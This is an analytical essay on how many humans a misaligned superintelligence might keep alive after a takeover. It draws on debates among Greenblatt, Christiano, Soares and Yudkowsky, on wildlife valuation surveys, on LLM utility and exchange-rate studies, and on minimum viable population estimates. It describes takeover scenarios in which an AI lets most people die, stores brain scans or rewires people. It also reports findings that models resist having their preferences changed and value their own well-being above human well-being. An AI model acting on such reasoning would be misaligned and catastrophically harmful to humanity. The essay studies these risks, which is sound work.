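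The two preferences in that comparison favour different numbers. Not wanting a civilisation to die out is a saturating preference, because a modest population of octopuses would satisfy it. But the preference that the octopuses not be treated badly applies to each of them, and killing most of them would surely count as treating them badly.

The discussion under the essay includes an extreme version of the saturating case. On this argument, a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could do without even uploads, because it could restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans as the first society. Everyone now alive would die, but humanity would have a future. An AI that wanted only that future could fully satisfy its preference with N at zero.

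Another participant there called the balance very fragile. If the AI valued humans a little less, relative to its other uses for the same resources, they would die out, and if it valued them a little more, they would have some actual power. This fairly describes per-person concern, where a small change in v can decide the whole outcome. A saturating preference is much less sensitive, since K can fall to a millionth of its original value and the number of survivors drops by only about two-thirds. An AI with a saturating preference would more reliably keep somebody alive than one with per-person concern, but it would be much worse for almost everyone alive.

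### Caring by share or by amount

The model measures everything as a share of the AI's resources, which fits the slight caring Greenblatt has in mind. An AI that cared in absolute terms would give up no more than a fixed number of stars, however many it controlled.

Suppose an AI with a saturating preference would give up at most a million stars to have humans. If 10^21 stars are within reach, that is 10^-15 of the total. With s at 10,000, the AI would keep nobody if keeping everyone took a billionth of the total resources. It would keep about 585,000 people if each person needed only their upkeep.

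The commenter on the Redwood Research notes who compared the AI to a shopper choosing between peaches and apples was thinking of caring by amount. Even a shopper with some taste for variety, the commenter wrote, might buy only their five favourite fruits and never get to apples, their tenth favourite. So a slight preference would save Earth only if each further galaxy were worth less to the AI than the last, or if the AI strongly liked variety. Greenblatt had treated small motives as enough unless something got in the way. The commenter thought this was backwards, because small motives would not be enough unless something else about the AI made them count.

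The same commenter gave a toy example in which a model replaces galaxies with things it likes, and a preserved Earth is one of the options. If the model makes each choice in a single step, with some randomness, there is a reasonable chance that it will pick Earth at some point. If each choice requires a plan with many steps, the model has many opportunities to switch to something it likes more, and Earth's chance of surviving drops dramatically. So the option a model would pick if asked for a quick choice could be a poor guide to what it would end up doing. This seems right for a preference that shows up only as an occasional choice, but it counts against Greenblatt's view only if the slight caring he expects is of that kind.

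He said that it wasn't, and denied assuming that galaxies had diminishing value or that the AI liked variety. He said he would call the apples case a slight preference rather than slight caring. He conceded that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who merely happened to be using some of the matter at the start. But he said people often care about other things, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

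He also asked another commenter to imagine that humans had kept control and met aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet and not be turned into computing hardware. He asked whether we would do something to them as bad as killing them. He was arguing that this sort of caring is plausible, but his example also suggests that he means caring about what the aliens want. We wouldn't be respecting their wishes if we left five thousand of them alive and killed the rest.

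The first commenter accepted that caring by share describes some human behaviour, and might describe a mind whose parts bargain with each other like a parliament, but thought it a bad fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Another critic thought it was absurd to expect a superintelligence to have human-like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care much less than proportionally about larger quantities, because such a general tendency would badly damage many of its abilities. Greenblatt answered that a superintelligence might have quite inhuman preferences that still weren't proportional to resources, and that it wasn't obvious that advanced minds would care only about how matter ends up at cosmic scales.

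The argument about damaged abilities seems too strong. An AI that ignored the difference between a thousand chips and a million would plan badly, but an AI could track that difference and still have a final preference that levels off, just as an accountant can be exact about money without wanting much of it. The point about training is harder to answer, because nobody knows how a superintelligence's preferences would form.

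Another commenter raised the problem of too many rival causes again and added a second problem. The AI might consider the best use of each block of resources and find every time that humans came just short. This commenter found it odd to be confident that neither problem would arise. In that conversation, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to devote more than one part in ten billion of their resources to it. He said he had become a bit less optimistic since writing the notes. One part in ten billion is six times what a month's delay would take. If keeping everyone alive took a billionth, and the amount grew in proportion to the number of people, one part in ten billion would be enough for 800 million.

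One author estimated how much computing the AI would give up for each person it kept alive, assuming that a comfortable human life requires 100 times the person's own weight in matter and that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10^35 operations a second. Keeping one person alive for one second would then use up about 10^39 operations, or some three billion years of work for all the computers that now exist. The author thought that this ruled out living humans after a takeover. On the same assumptions, however, each person needs eight tonnes of matter, and everybody together needs 64 billion tonnes, about a hundred-billionth of the mass of the Earth. An AI that cares about the share of its resources it gives up would therefore hardly notice the sacrifice, although it would seem large to an AI that cares about the absolute amount.

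### Scope insensitivity can cut both ways

Some people have wondered whether it would be safer to give AIs scope-insensitive goals on purpose. *Would a scope insensitive AGI be less likely to incapacitate* discusses such goals, which don't become much more important as their scale increases. An AI with a scope-insensitive goal of reducing suffering might see little difference between sparing millions of people a minor inconvenience and sparing a few people a major disaster.

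If an AI with billions of galaxies cares little about losing a few, it could easily decide to wait a month or a year while people got to safety. But if it cares just as little about the number of people, eight billion may be worth scarcely more to it than eight thousand. It would then give up a lot to have humans but keep very few, much like the AI that would give up a millionth of its resources and keeps 205,000 people.

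Everyone is more likely to live if the AI's concern grows roughly in proportion to the number of people but less than proportionally with the number of galaxies. This combination isn't absurd, because people have wishes and galaxies are only resources. An AI that respected those wishes would have a reason to count people one at a time that it didn't have for galaxies. Without that respect, it's hard to see why the AI would care how many people there were but not how many galaxies it had.

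## Whether the preference would be for the people now alive

An AI could want eight billion humans to exist without having any reason to keep the current eight billion alive. If it didn't care which humans existed, it could let us die and make others later.

### Individuals, the species and likeness

A preference for existing individuals is about particular people, and nobody else can replace them. An AI with this preference would try to keep alive everyone who was living at the time of the takeover. It would count each death as a loss, however many babies were born afterward.

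A preference for the species is a preference that humans continue to exist. A few thousand people and their descendants would satisfy it. The AI could choose whoever was easiest to keep alive, or whoever would make the best founders. The best founders would probably be young, healthy adults from many parts of the world, so the AI would have little reason to include anyone over fifty.

An AI with a preference for likeness would value anything that has what it likes about humans, such as conversation or gratitude. It might make trillions of beings that resemble us and keep none of us. In a comment on the Redwood Research notes, one reader expected that if any human-related goals survived in an AI that took over, the result in 99% of cases would be crude simulated humans praising its work around the clock. The reader said the 99% figure was made up.

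People have some of these preferences without the others. One participant in the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares loathed factory farming and would have spent a large fraction of their own resources to end it, but wouldn't have minded a future with no chickens. They cared about individual chickens but not about the species. Conservation is usually the reverse. Another participant noted that we do a lot to protect endangered species but almost nothing about what individual animals want. The same person argued that an AI trying to satisfy our wishes would surely notice that we don't want to die, or at least don't want to die out as a species. The second wish could be satisfied even if nearly eight billion people died.

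### Growing the population back

Suppose an AI keeps five thousand people, and every couple raises four children. The population doubles with each generation and is back to eight billion in about 21 generations, or a little over 500 years. A patient AI could wait that long. By then its industry would have spread far beyond Earth, and housing eight billion people would take a negligible share of its resources.

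An AI that cared as much about the eight-billionth human as the first might still let nearly everyone die, if it cared about how many humans there were and not which ones. If keeping everyone alive meant a month's delay, it could avoid the delay, and the loss of about a quarter of a galaxy, by regrowing the population later. It would have fewer humans than it wanted for five centuries, which is very little out of billions of years. If keeping everyone alive caused no delay, the AI would gain almost nothing by replacing them, and would probably keep the people already alive.

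An AI could restart humanity from genetic data without keeping anyone alive. Greenblatt's definition of extinction doesn't count as survivors any humans whom an AI creates later and who don't really descend from anyone now living. Even if a person grown from a dead donor's genome counted as the donor's descendant under this definition, which is debatable, the AI would not have kept the donor alive.

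None of this would satisfy a preference for the people now alive, because creating someone in 2500 does nothing for anyone alive today. But that preference wouldn't guarantee that the species survived. An AI that cared only about existing people might look after all of us for as long as we lived and be indifferent to whether we had children, unless it also respected our wish to have them.

### Distortion by the AI's other aims

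Yudkowsky and Soares think a weak preference for humans would probably not be one that we'd want. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish two meanings of "slightly aligned" that people confuse. An AI could have all of human values at a very low weight, so that after doing most of what it wanted elsewhere, it would use the small remainder well for us. Or it could have only some parts of human values. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might give us the same best day forever.

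They don't expect that particular outcome, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could probably have included novelty. They find it easier to imagine an AI with drives resembling curiosity and an interest in conservation, which people might call humane. But the AI might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its tastes, much as humans who sincerely want to preserve nature might, with enough power, edit it to remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites.

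Editing people would also take very few resources. Say an AI gives a weight of one to leaving people as they are and a weight of two to people not quarrelling, and both are tiny compared with its interest in galaxies. Making everyone placid would use almost none of its resources, so its interest in galaxies would hardly affect the decision, and it would edit us. If a trillionth of an AI's motivation is enough to save us because saving us takes so few resources, it is also enough to change us. One participant in the 2023 exchange asked why an AI with that much concern for weak agents wouldn't enjoy power over others just as much, and thought it might be better if such an AI killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about what happens to humans in ways that conflict with what we want, but he disputed the claim that it would kill us out of indifference.

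If a small aim concerns the planet, the AI can pursue it and still keep people alive in shelters. If the aim is to change the people themselves, shelters don't resolve the conflict, because there is only one of each person. The AI could instead copy people and edit the copies. Soares doubted that humans with plenty to spare would do something similar for an alien civilisation, making two copies of it so that they could grant the wishes of one and teach the other the meaning of friendship.

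The supplement also considers an AI that uses a millionth or a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would acquire this preference just by meeting the idea in its training data, which seems to them a human quirk. Even if it did, the phrase could be read in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, in which case humanity would last until somebody wished for its destruction. It might first separate people so that they couldn't kill each other, then let most of them ruin their own lives with careless wishes. It might build us a small world and satisfy our spite as fully as our love, or hold us to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might upload everybody and leave us alone, until the first uploads to master their new environment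 made themselves permanent dictators.

They offer these as examples, not predictions. In most of them, the AI starts by keeping roughly everyone alive, so they are a better reason to fear how it would treat us than to expect it to keep only a few.

### Whether existing people would be the best humans

Replying to Greenblatt's notes, Soares added that existing people probably wouldn't best satisfy an AI's weak preference about humans. If they did, he wrote, the result would probably be unpleasant.

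If the AI's preference is for beings like humans, he is very probably right that the people now alive would not be the best way to satisfy it. Out of all the beings an AI could make, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the ones it liked best were the eight billion who already exist. If the preference is for existing individuals, replacements would not satisfy it, although the AI might still want to edit those individuals. His reply therefore depends on a prediction about which kind of preference an AI would have.

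Yudkowsky doubts for a similar reason that humans would be worth keeping as they are. In the Bankless *Transcript*, he says we keep cows because they turn grass into meat, which we can't do ourselves, and because we can't yet redesign a cow from scratch. He expects superintelligences to be better designers than natural selection. An AI that wanted something humans provide could then build a better source of it.

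Another participant in the 2023 exchange thought that an AI that cared about something human-like would take an idealised human as its standard. He suggested, very speculatively, that for an AI trained on text this might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text. He also expected that, after enough reflection, he would not favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could have existed. He compared this to how people stopped caring about gods because the idea no longer seemed to describe anything real, not because anyone decided to be harsh to them.

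Greenblatt thought this implied that humans, on reflection, would cause human extinction, which he found implausible. He might accept being switched off if the resources had a better use, but he wouldn't want to end the lives of people who preferred to keep living. Someone else argued that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own reflection to keep that kindness recognisable. The reply was that the change needn't horrify the AI as it happened, even if the result horrified us.

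### Asking people what they want

Christiano answered the distortion argument by saying that beings with preferences can tell you what they want. If people were trying to help some creatures and the creatures hated the plan, the people would try a different one. He allowed that some utilitarians who hadn't reflected might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. He expected most people to ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to die, and therefore not kill them.

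Soares worried about harm that nobody would object to at the time. People's wishes aren't very consistent, and they might agree to every step of a process whose outcome they would have rejected at the start. Plenty of teenagers have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. He also asked what an AI that satisfied preferences would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans have the pure kind of concern that Christiano described. He said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop until they learned the meaning of friendship.

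Christiano replied that respecting someone's preferences normally includes respecting their autonomy, and that an AI wouldn't have to work out what we would want after ideal reflection just to avoid killing everyone. That seems right. Another participant pointed out that anyone afraid of ruining a weaker species by giving it power could leave it alone. Someone else tested the human example by imagining aliens whose conventional morality tells them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. But those humans would be overriding the aliens' wishes to keep them alive, so their intervention would not be much of a precedent for killing us.

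The argument moved Soares slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them, because AIs might commonly end up caring about existing agents. He gave this at least a one-in-a-thousand chance and wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude. Such an AI would have a reason to keep everyone now alive, in some warped form.

Greenblatt defended a more specific rule that an AI should not upload people who would consider it death unless there was no better option. He thought this was a natural thing for an AI to respect, and that keeping people physically alive instead would take few extra resources. One critic called respect for the preferences of existing agents a very narrow target, and thought that if we could build an AI likely to hit it, we would have solved 90% of alignment. Greenblatt replied that humans respect such preferences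 to some extent, and that he thought AIs were reasonably likely to as well, even if companies worked on alignment only as much as was commercially useful.

The critic objected that this generalised from one example. If it were true, the critic added, alignment should be fairly easy, since we would only need to amplify the caring. But an AI might happen to care slightly about us without anybody knowing how to find and strengthen that preference. Strengthening it might also produce an AI that was very careful not to kill us but still took everything else.

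Yudkowsky's claim that getting an AI to care a little is the same problem as getting it to care fully is partly right, since giving a preference less weight doesn't make it simpler to specify. But some preferences are simpler to specify than others. A preference for a future that is wonderful by human standards might have to include nearly everything humans value. Much less might be needed for a preference against killing people who object to being killed, though the AI would still have to share our idea of what a person is and what counts as killing one.

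People don't usually want to remake their friends to suit their own tastes. A participant in the earlier debate gave this as an exception to the distortion argument but didn't expect AIs to share it. He argued that humans learned over thousands of years to care for each other well, partly because people who were cared for badly objected and had enough power to make others stop. He expected an AI's care for us to be more like our care for animals or cultures. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would leave us as we are, because after a takeover we couldn't make it listen to our objections.

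Greenblatt's notes contain another reason, although he uses it to argue that AIs are unlikely to want to remake us to fit goals left over from training. He thinks that on reflection they would probably endorse something less specific than caring about the state of the humans now alive. Reflection could also weaken a wish to protect us. It would do us no harm if the AI came to care about whatever weak agents exist, since that includes each of us. But if it came to care about humans in general, keeping a few thousand alive might be enough to satisfy it.

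### Uploads and stored copies

When Greenblatt asks whether someone uploaded without consent would be fine with it on reflection, he includes what happens to them afterward, so uploading people into a life they strongly dislike can count as killing them. He also counts changing someone without informed consent as death if it makes them an extremely different person or if they would consider the change about as bad as dying. He gives the example of an AI that rewires everybody's brain to approve of it.

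Consent is easy to get from people with no good alternatives. A commenter imagined an AI that offers us death, a modest life in a shelter, or an uploaded life a thousand times better. The commenter thought most people might choose the upload, but that this would be ambiguous consent at best. Another commenter expected many religious people to fear being uploaded more than an ordinary death. Greenblatt agreed that some cases are messy, but said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much.

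He also agrees that being kept as a paused copy counts as death if nobody ever runs the copy. The copy has no experiences, makes no choices, and never does anything the person hoped to do. It preserves the information needed to continue the person's life, but the life doesn't continue.

Greenblatt expects that an AI with any motive to run its stored copies would do so, because running some uploads takes extremely few resources on a cosmic scale. But an AI that wanted human company might run a few hundred copies and leave everyone else paused. If the AI first ran a copy after a billion years, perhaps for an alien buyer, it's also hard to say whether the person had been dead in the meantime. Greenblatt's definition of extinction covers only the first 300 years.

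### Ten thousand altered people and eight billion scans

Suppose that after a takeover the AI keeps 10,000 people alive, alters them so that they are always content, and stores brain scans of everyone else without running them.

Keeping 10,000 people alive would satisfy a preference for the species, as long as they were still human and had children. The scans would be backup records. The preference would be satisfied whether the AI let the population grow or held it at 10,000 forever.

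The AI could satisfy a preference for likeness even better with these people, because it would have edited them to be more like the humans it wanted. It might use the scans as material for further designs and then delete them. The next generation could be less like us than the first.

The same arrangement would be a nearly total failure for an AI that cared about existing individuals. Almost eight billion people would be stored as scans, and running them would take little more than electricity. Leaving them paused for centuries would be strong evidence that the AI didn't care about them as individuals. Running the scans would bring back only the people who would accept an uploaded life as their own. For anyone who would consider uploading death, the AI would have had to keep their body alive.

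How many people survive on Greenblatt's definition depends on what the AI did to the 10,000. If it made them a little more cheerful and they were glad of it, they survive and everyone else is dead, at least until the AI runs their scans. A person chosen at random would have a one-in-800,000 chance of being among the survivors. If the AI rewired the 10,000 into extremely different people without their consent, nobody now alive would have survived, even though there would be 10,000 happy people who looked the same as before.

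## How humans and current AI models weigh numbers when they value others

Economists have measured what people say they would pay to save different numbers of animals, and AI researchers have measured which outcomes language models choose when the number of lives varies. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can test how a superintelligence's concern for humans would grow with the number of humans. Much of it also depends on how the researchers asked the question.

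### A survey about dying birds

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon's economists expected the authorities to base part of their damage claim on contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something they can't buy, such as the survival of wildlife they will never see. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes the experiments Exxon paid for to test the method.

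One experiment was about migratory waterfowl, which die when they land on ponds of waste oil. The researchers gave three separate groups of people questionnaires about saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. People gave "essentially the same answer" for all three numbers, though Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion survey, which compared preventing small oil spills with preventing all spills, had a similar result.

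This is an extreme form of scope insensitivity. An AI whose concern for humans worked this way would value keeping 2,000 of us alive about as much as keeping 200,000 alive.

Exxon stood to benefit from the result, because a survey method that gives similar answers for 2,000 birds and 200,000 is poor evidence in a damage claim. The researchers say that Exxon didn't influence what they studied or how. Their result was influential, and in 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration wanted later surveys to show that answers change with the size of the harm.

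The survey's design matters more here than its funding, because each respondent saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, one of the team, argued in a foreword to the 2010 edition that this is harder than any choice people make in a shop, where they can see the alternatives and compare them. He cited work by Foster and Mourato, who found that people were more sensitive to quantity when they chose between several options than when they valued only one. He still thought it difficult to establish whether survey answers respond to quantity.

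Someone who reads about 20,000 birds, and sees no other number, has little idea whether that is a lot. A superintelligence deciding how many humans to keep would see and understand every number it could choose. Its situation would be more like the shopper's, so the number would probably matter more to it than the bird survey suggests.

### Twice as many whales

Other surveys do find that people pay more to save more of a species. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) combined 67 estimates from 31 American studies and found that payments rose with the percentage change in the animals' population. Because it didn't measure the change as a number of animals, the result doesn't show that people would pay more for a species with a million members than for one with a thousand. This is less of a problem when applied to humans, because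 an AI choosing between five thousand people and eight billion is choosing what percentage of one population to keep.

How steeply payments rise depends on the equation. When Richardson and Loomis related the logarithm of the payment to the logarithm of the percentage, their results implied that doubling the percentage raises the payment by between 64% and 94%, which is not far from proportional. They also fitted a straight line, which predicts that a household that isn't visiting the animals would pay about $48 a year for 50% more of some marine mammal and about $53 for 100% more, an increase of only about a tenth. Both kinds of equation explain about 70% of the variation in what they model, so the fit gives little reason to prefer either.

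Most of these comparisons are between different species in different surveys. One of the included studies, by Loomis and Larson, has a more informative direct comparison. California households offered $23.65 a year for 50% more gray whales and $26.53 for 100% more. Visitors offered $36.56 and $43.46. Doubling the gain therefore raised the offers by 12% and 19%. People noticed the difference, but they cared far less about the second half of the gain than about the first.

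Across the whole set of studies, visitors' payments also rose faster with animal numbers than other households' payments did, nearly seven times as fast in the straight-line equation. Richardson and Loomis's explanation is that visitors get some use from the animals as well as valuing their existence. An AI that wanted to talk to humans or watch them might likewise want more of us than one that merely liked having some exist.

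If people cared mainly about a species not dying out, they should pay more to prevent a loss than to get a gain. Richardson and Loomis expected this but found no significant difference, though the surveys may have been too crude to detect one. Pannell (2019), in *The worth of wildlife*, complained that people in many surveys were asked about "protecting" a species without being told the threat or how much protection they would be buying. In a later meta-analysis of 109 estimates from 19 countries, Pannell and his colleagues found that people offered significantly more for threatened species. That fits a preference that fades once a species is safe, but people could also be responding to urgency.

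Valuation guidance from the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife assumes that people's preference for more habitat weakens as the amount grows. It allows a constant value per acre for 10,000 acres but not for a million, because at some point people may have enough. This is standard economic reasoning and seems right for habitat, but the guidance doesn't give the acreage at which the value per acre starts to fall.

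### Zoos, wild animals and miners

Zoos come closest to doing what the argument for a small spared population predicts. A zoo breeding programme usually aims to preserve a set share of a species' genetic diversity for a set period, not to have as many animals as possible. Once it has enough animals, more of them just take up space. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had plenty of animals with similar genes.

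Zoos have limited space and money, but a superintelligence might not. People tend to want more animals when they have more room. Recovery plans for wild species usually aim for populations that can sustain themselves across some part of their natural range, which takes more animals than a captive breeding programme. These plans still have a target, and conservationists don't normally consider animals beyond the target as important as those needed to reach it.

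People treat each other very differently. A mine rescue team keeps digging even after it has brought up enough miners to keep the village going. When deciding whether to pay for a safer road junction, governments commonly multiply the number of deaths it would prevent by a fixed sum per life. This is almost purely per-person concern, at least for strangers within one country.

The surveys about birds and whales may therefore badly understate how much numbers would matter to an AI that cared about us in the way we care about one another. One participant in the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Soares expected an AI's concern for us to resemble our concern for animals, and in that case the surveys would be a better guide.

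### How language models choose between numbers of lives

A language model has no money of its own to offer, so researchers ask it to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models, to see whether their choices were consistent enough to count as a system of values. The method has four steps:

1. Describe possible outcomes in short sentences, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth.
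2. Show the model two of them and have it answer only "A" or "B". Repeat the question, normally ten times, and swap the order of the outcomes. Models with no clear preference often pick the same letter every time, and swapping the order turns those answers into a tie.
3. Find the scores, or utilities, that best predict all the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, to allow for inconsistent answers.
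4. To study quantities, use outcomes such as a number of lives saved, and fit a curve to show how utility rises with the number.

The scores predict choices through the equation

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where P is the chance that the model picks x, and Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the gap equals the combined spread on the bottom line, the model picks x about 84% of the time. The scores predicted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest ones the researchers found circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) less than 1% of the time.

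For quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and report that it often fits very well. This is the logarithmic preference of the earlier model, which led the AI to keep everyone if each further person took few enough resources. On such a curve, going from one person to five thousand adds 37% as much utility as going from one person to eight billion.

An agent that cared equally about every person and an agent with a logarithmic preference would both choose more lives over fewer, so the shape of the curve depends on how reliably the model chooses. If a model picks 100 lives over 10 as reliably as it picks 10,000 over 1,000, the method gives the two gaps the same size and produces a logarithmic curve. That curve might reflect how much the model values each further life, or only how well it distinguishes the numbers.

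We can distinguish the two agents by offering them gambles. The logarithmic agent is indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000. The agent with per-person concern prefers the gamble, which saves 505 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles and found that larger models gave a gamble a utility close to the average utility of its possible results. This is some reason to take the sizes of the gaps between the models' utilities seriously. But their examples involve money and an election, and the same test with large numbers of lives would be much better evidence.

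### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results come from comparing the curves for different groups. The choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It may deny preferring people from one country when asked directly.

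These ratios could come from a weak response to numbers rather than strong prejudice. If the curves for two groups have the same slope, a, and their heights differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). If that rate is ten to one, a model with half the slope and the same d would have a rate of a hundred to one. When a model barely responds to the number of people, even a slight preference for one group takes many more lives in the other to outweigh. GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio may result more from its weak response to the number of people than from how it regarded Americans.

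Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applied a similar method to newer models and reported even larger ratios. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued the lives of undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as much as those of US immigration officers. The ratios varied a lot between models. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people about a twentieth as much, while Grok 4 Fast was roughly even-handed about race and sex. Arctotherium believes that xAI, which makes Grok, did this deliberately, though that is a guess. This is one blogger's informal work, and it is better evidence that the ratios differ between models than for any particular ratio.

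### Whether the choices survive a change of wording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the answers of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and put them after long extracts from software projects. The utilities hardly changed.

Changing the task had a much larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They let the models reason before answering, and compared the results with those from asking the question directly. The broad order of different categories of outcome stayed much the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted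 by a median factor of 2.47. That would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one.

More capable models weren't more stable. In a related experiment about countries, Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences between tasks in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, and in only 15 for the smallest model. So a model can answer bare questions very consistently and still choose differently when the same choice comes up in its work. But a model whose exchange rate between two groups changes may still prefer more lives to fewer within each group, and that preference matters most here.

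Wording can also affect choices that are mainly about how many people die. In the trolley problem, a person can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of this problem and a related one, then tried four versions of the prompt on four OpenAI models. Changing the prompt shifted the models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. Two studies that each used a different version could therefore have reached nearly opposite conclusions.

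*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found more stability. Models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately with the wording, but their decisions in described scenarios hardly changed across five versions of the prompt. But those versions all gave the same instructions in different words, so the result is closer to the robustness tests in *Utility Engineering* than to a change of task. Overall, it seems that paraphrasing a question makes little difference, while changing the model's task can make a large one.

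### From a model's answers to a later system's aims

Even in today's models, choices between two options labelled "A" and "B" predict other behaviour only moderately well. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

Economists can compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay. Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by a median of 35%. No comparable test exists for a model's stated choices about thousands of lives, because no model has had to make such a choice in reality.

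These preferences are also fairly easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. A superintelligence would presumably have had far more training, much of it for other purposes, and might then reconsider its own aims. If it noticed that it valued 200,000 people hardly more than 2,000, it might treat this as a mistake and start to give each person the same weight, as governments do with road deaths, or it might decide that the number of people had never mattered.

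*Utility Engineering* reports that larger models were less willing to choose futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strongest preferences. If later systems also resist such changes, they could keep the preferences they have when they become powerful. But this result comes from the same kind of forced choice as the exchange rates, so it is no more reliable than those rates.

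## How many humans a sample needs in order to last and to be worth studying

The model of a saturating preference used an invented value of 10,000 for s, the number of people it takes to make a good start on satisfying the AI. We can estimate s a little better for two motives, preserving humans and studying them, because biologists have estimated how many people a population needs in order to last, and statisticians know how much more a larger sample shows than a smaller one.

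### How small a population can last

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time. Conservation biologists have used the idea since the 1980s, though Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) note that its value remains controversial. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an estimated average of 7,316 adults and a median of 5,816 for 102 populations of vertebrates, mostly animals that people don't feed or vaccinate.

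Small populations can die out through bad luck, such as an epidemic or a generation with too few girls. They also become inbred, at a rate that depends on the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation by chance as fast as the real one does. Ne is usually smaller than the head count, because some people have no children and others have many.

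Biologists often measure variation by heterozygosity, the chance that the two copies of a gene that somebody inherits are different. It falls by 1/(2Ne) in each generation, so after t generations the share that remains is

(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, a population with an Ne of 50 keeps about 37% of its heterozygosity, while one with an Ne of 500 keeps about 90%.

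These two sizes are the basis of the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. As *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* explains, an Ne of 50 holds inbreeding to 1% per generation, which should prevent serious harm in the short term. An Ne of 500 should preserve enough variation for the population to adapt to new conditions indefinitely. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, argued for doubling both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* reports that other geneticists think the original numbers are high enough.

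*Dealing With the Complexity of Effective Population Size in Conservation Practice* gives a rule of thumb that Ne is a tenth of the head count for species without genetic data. By that rule, an Ne of 500 to 1,000 would require 5,000 to 10,000 people.

An AI that controlled how many children each person had could manage with far fewer people. In a population of constant size with N breeding adults, the effective population size (Ne) is roughly 4N/(V + 2), where V is the variance in the number of children per person. If births are random, V is about 2 and Ne is about N. If everybody has exactly two children, V is zero and Ne is 2N, so 250 breeding adults would be enough for an Ne of 500.

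The AI might not need an Ne of 500 either, since that figure is meant to let a population adapt to changes that nobody is managing. Hardly any livestock breeds reach the revised figure of 1,000, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, and the Swedish Mountain cattle it studies have an Ne of about 130. Farmers keep such breeds going by feeding the animals, treating their illnesses and choosing their mates. People in a sealed habitat would be in much the same position, so 50 or 100 seems the more relevant threshold for them.

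### Estimates for starships

The closest thing to a plan for a small, closed human population comes from designers of generation ships, spacecraft whose crews would live and die on the way to another star. Their estimates of how many people are needed range from 98 to 44,000.

The lowest estimate comes from *Computing the Minimal Crew* (2018), in which Marin and Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri b, a planet of the nearest star. Their program followed every crew member year by year, with random deaths, infertility, and a disaster in year 2500 that affected 30% of the crew. They forbade all inbreeding and ran the voyage 100 times for each number of founders. About half of the voyages succeeded with 50 founders, 94 to 98% with 68 founders, and all of them with 98 founders.

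These results assume that births were strictly controlled. Couples could have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and had to stop whenever the ship was 90% full. When Marin and Beluffi instead tried a fixed average of two children per woman, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. Two children per woman can't replace everyone if some people are infertile or die young. So the rule about births mattered much more than the number of founders.

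Also, 98 is only the number of people who set out. The ship had room for 500, and a successful crew grew to about 450, so 450 is the better figure for how many people someone would have to keep. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program left out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of genetic variants.

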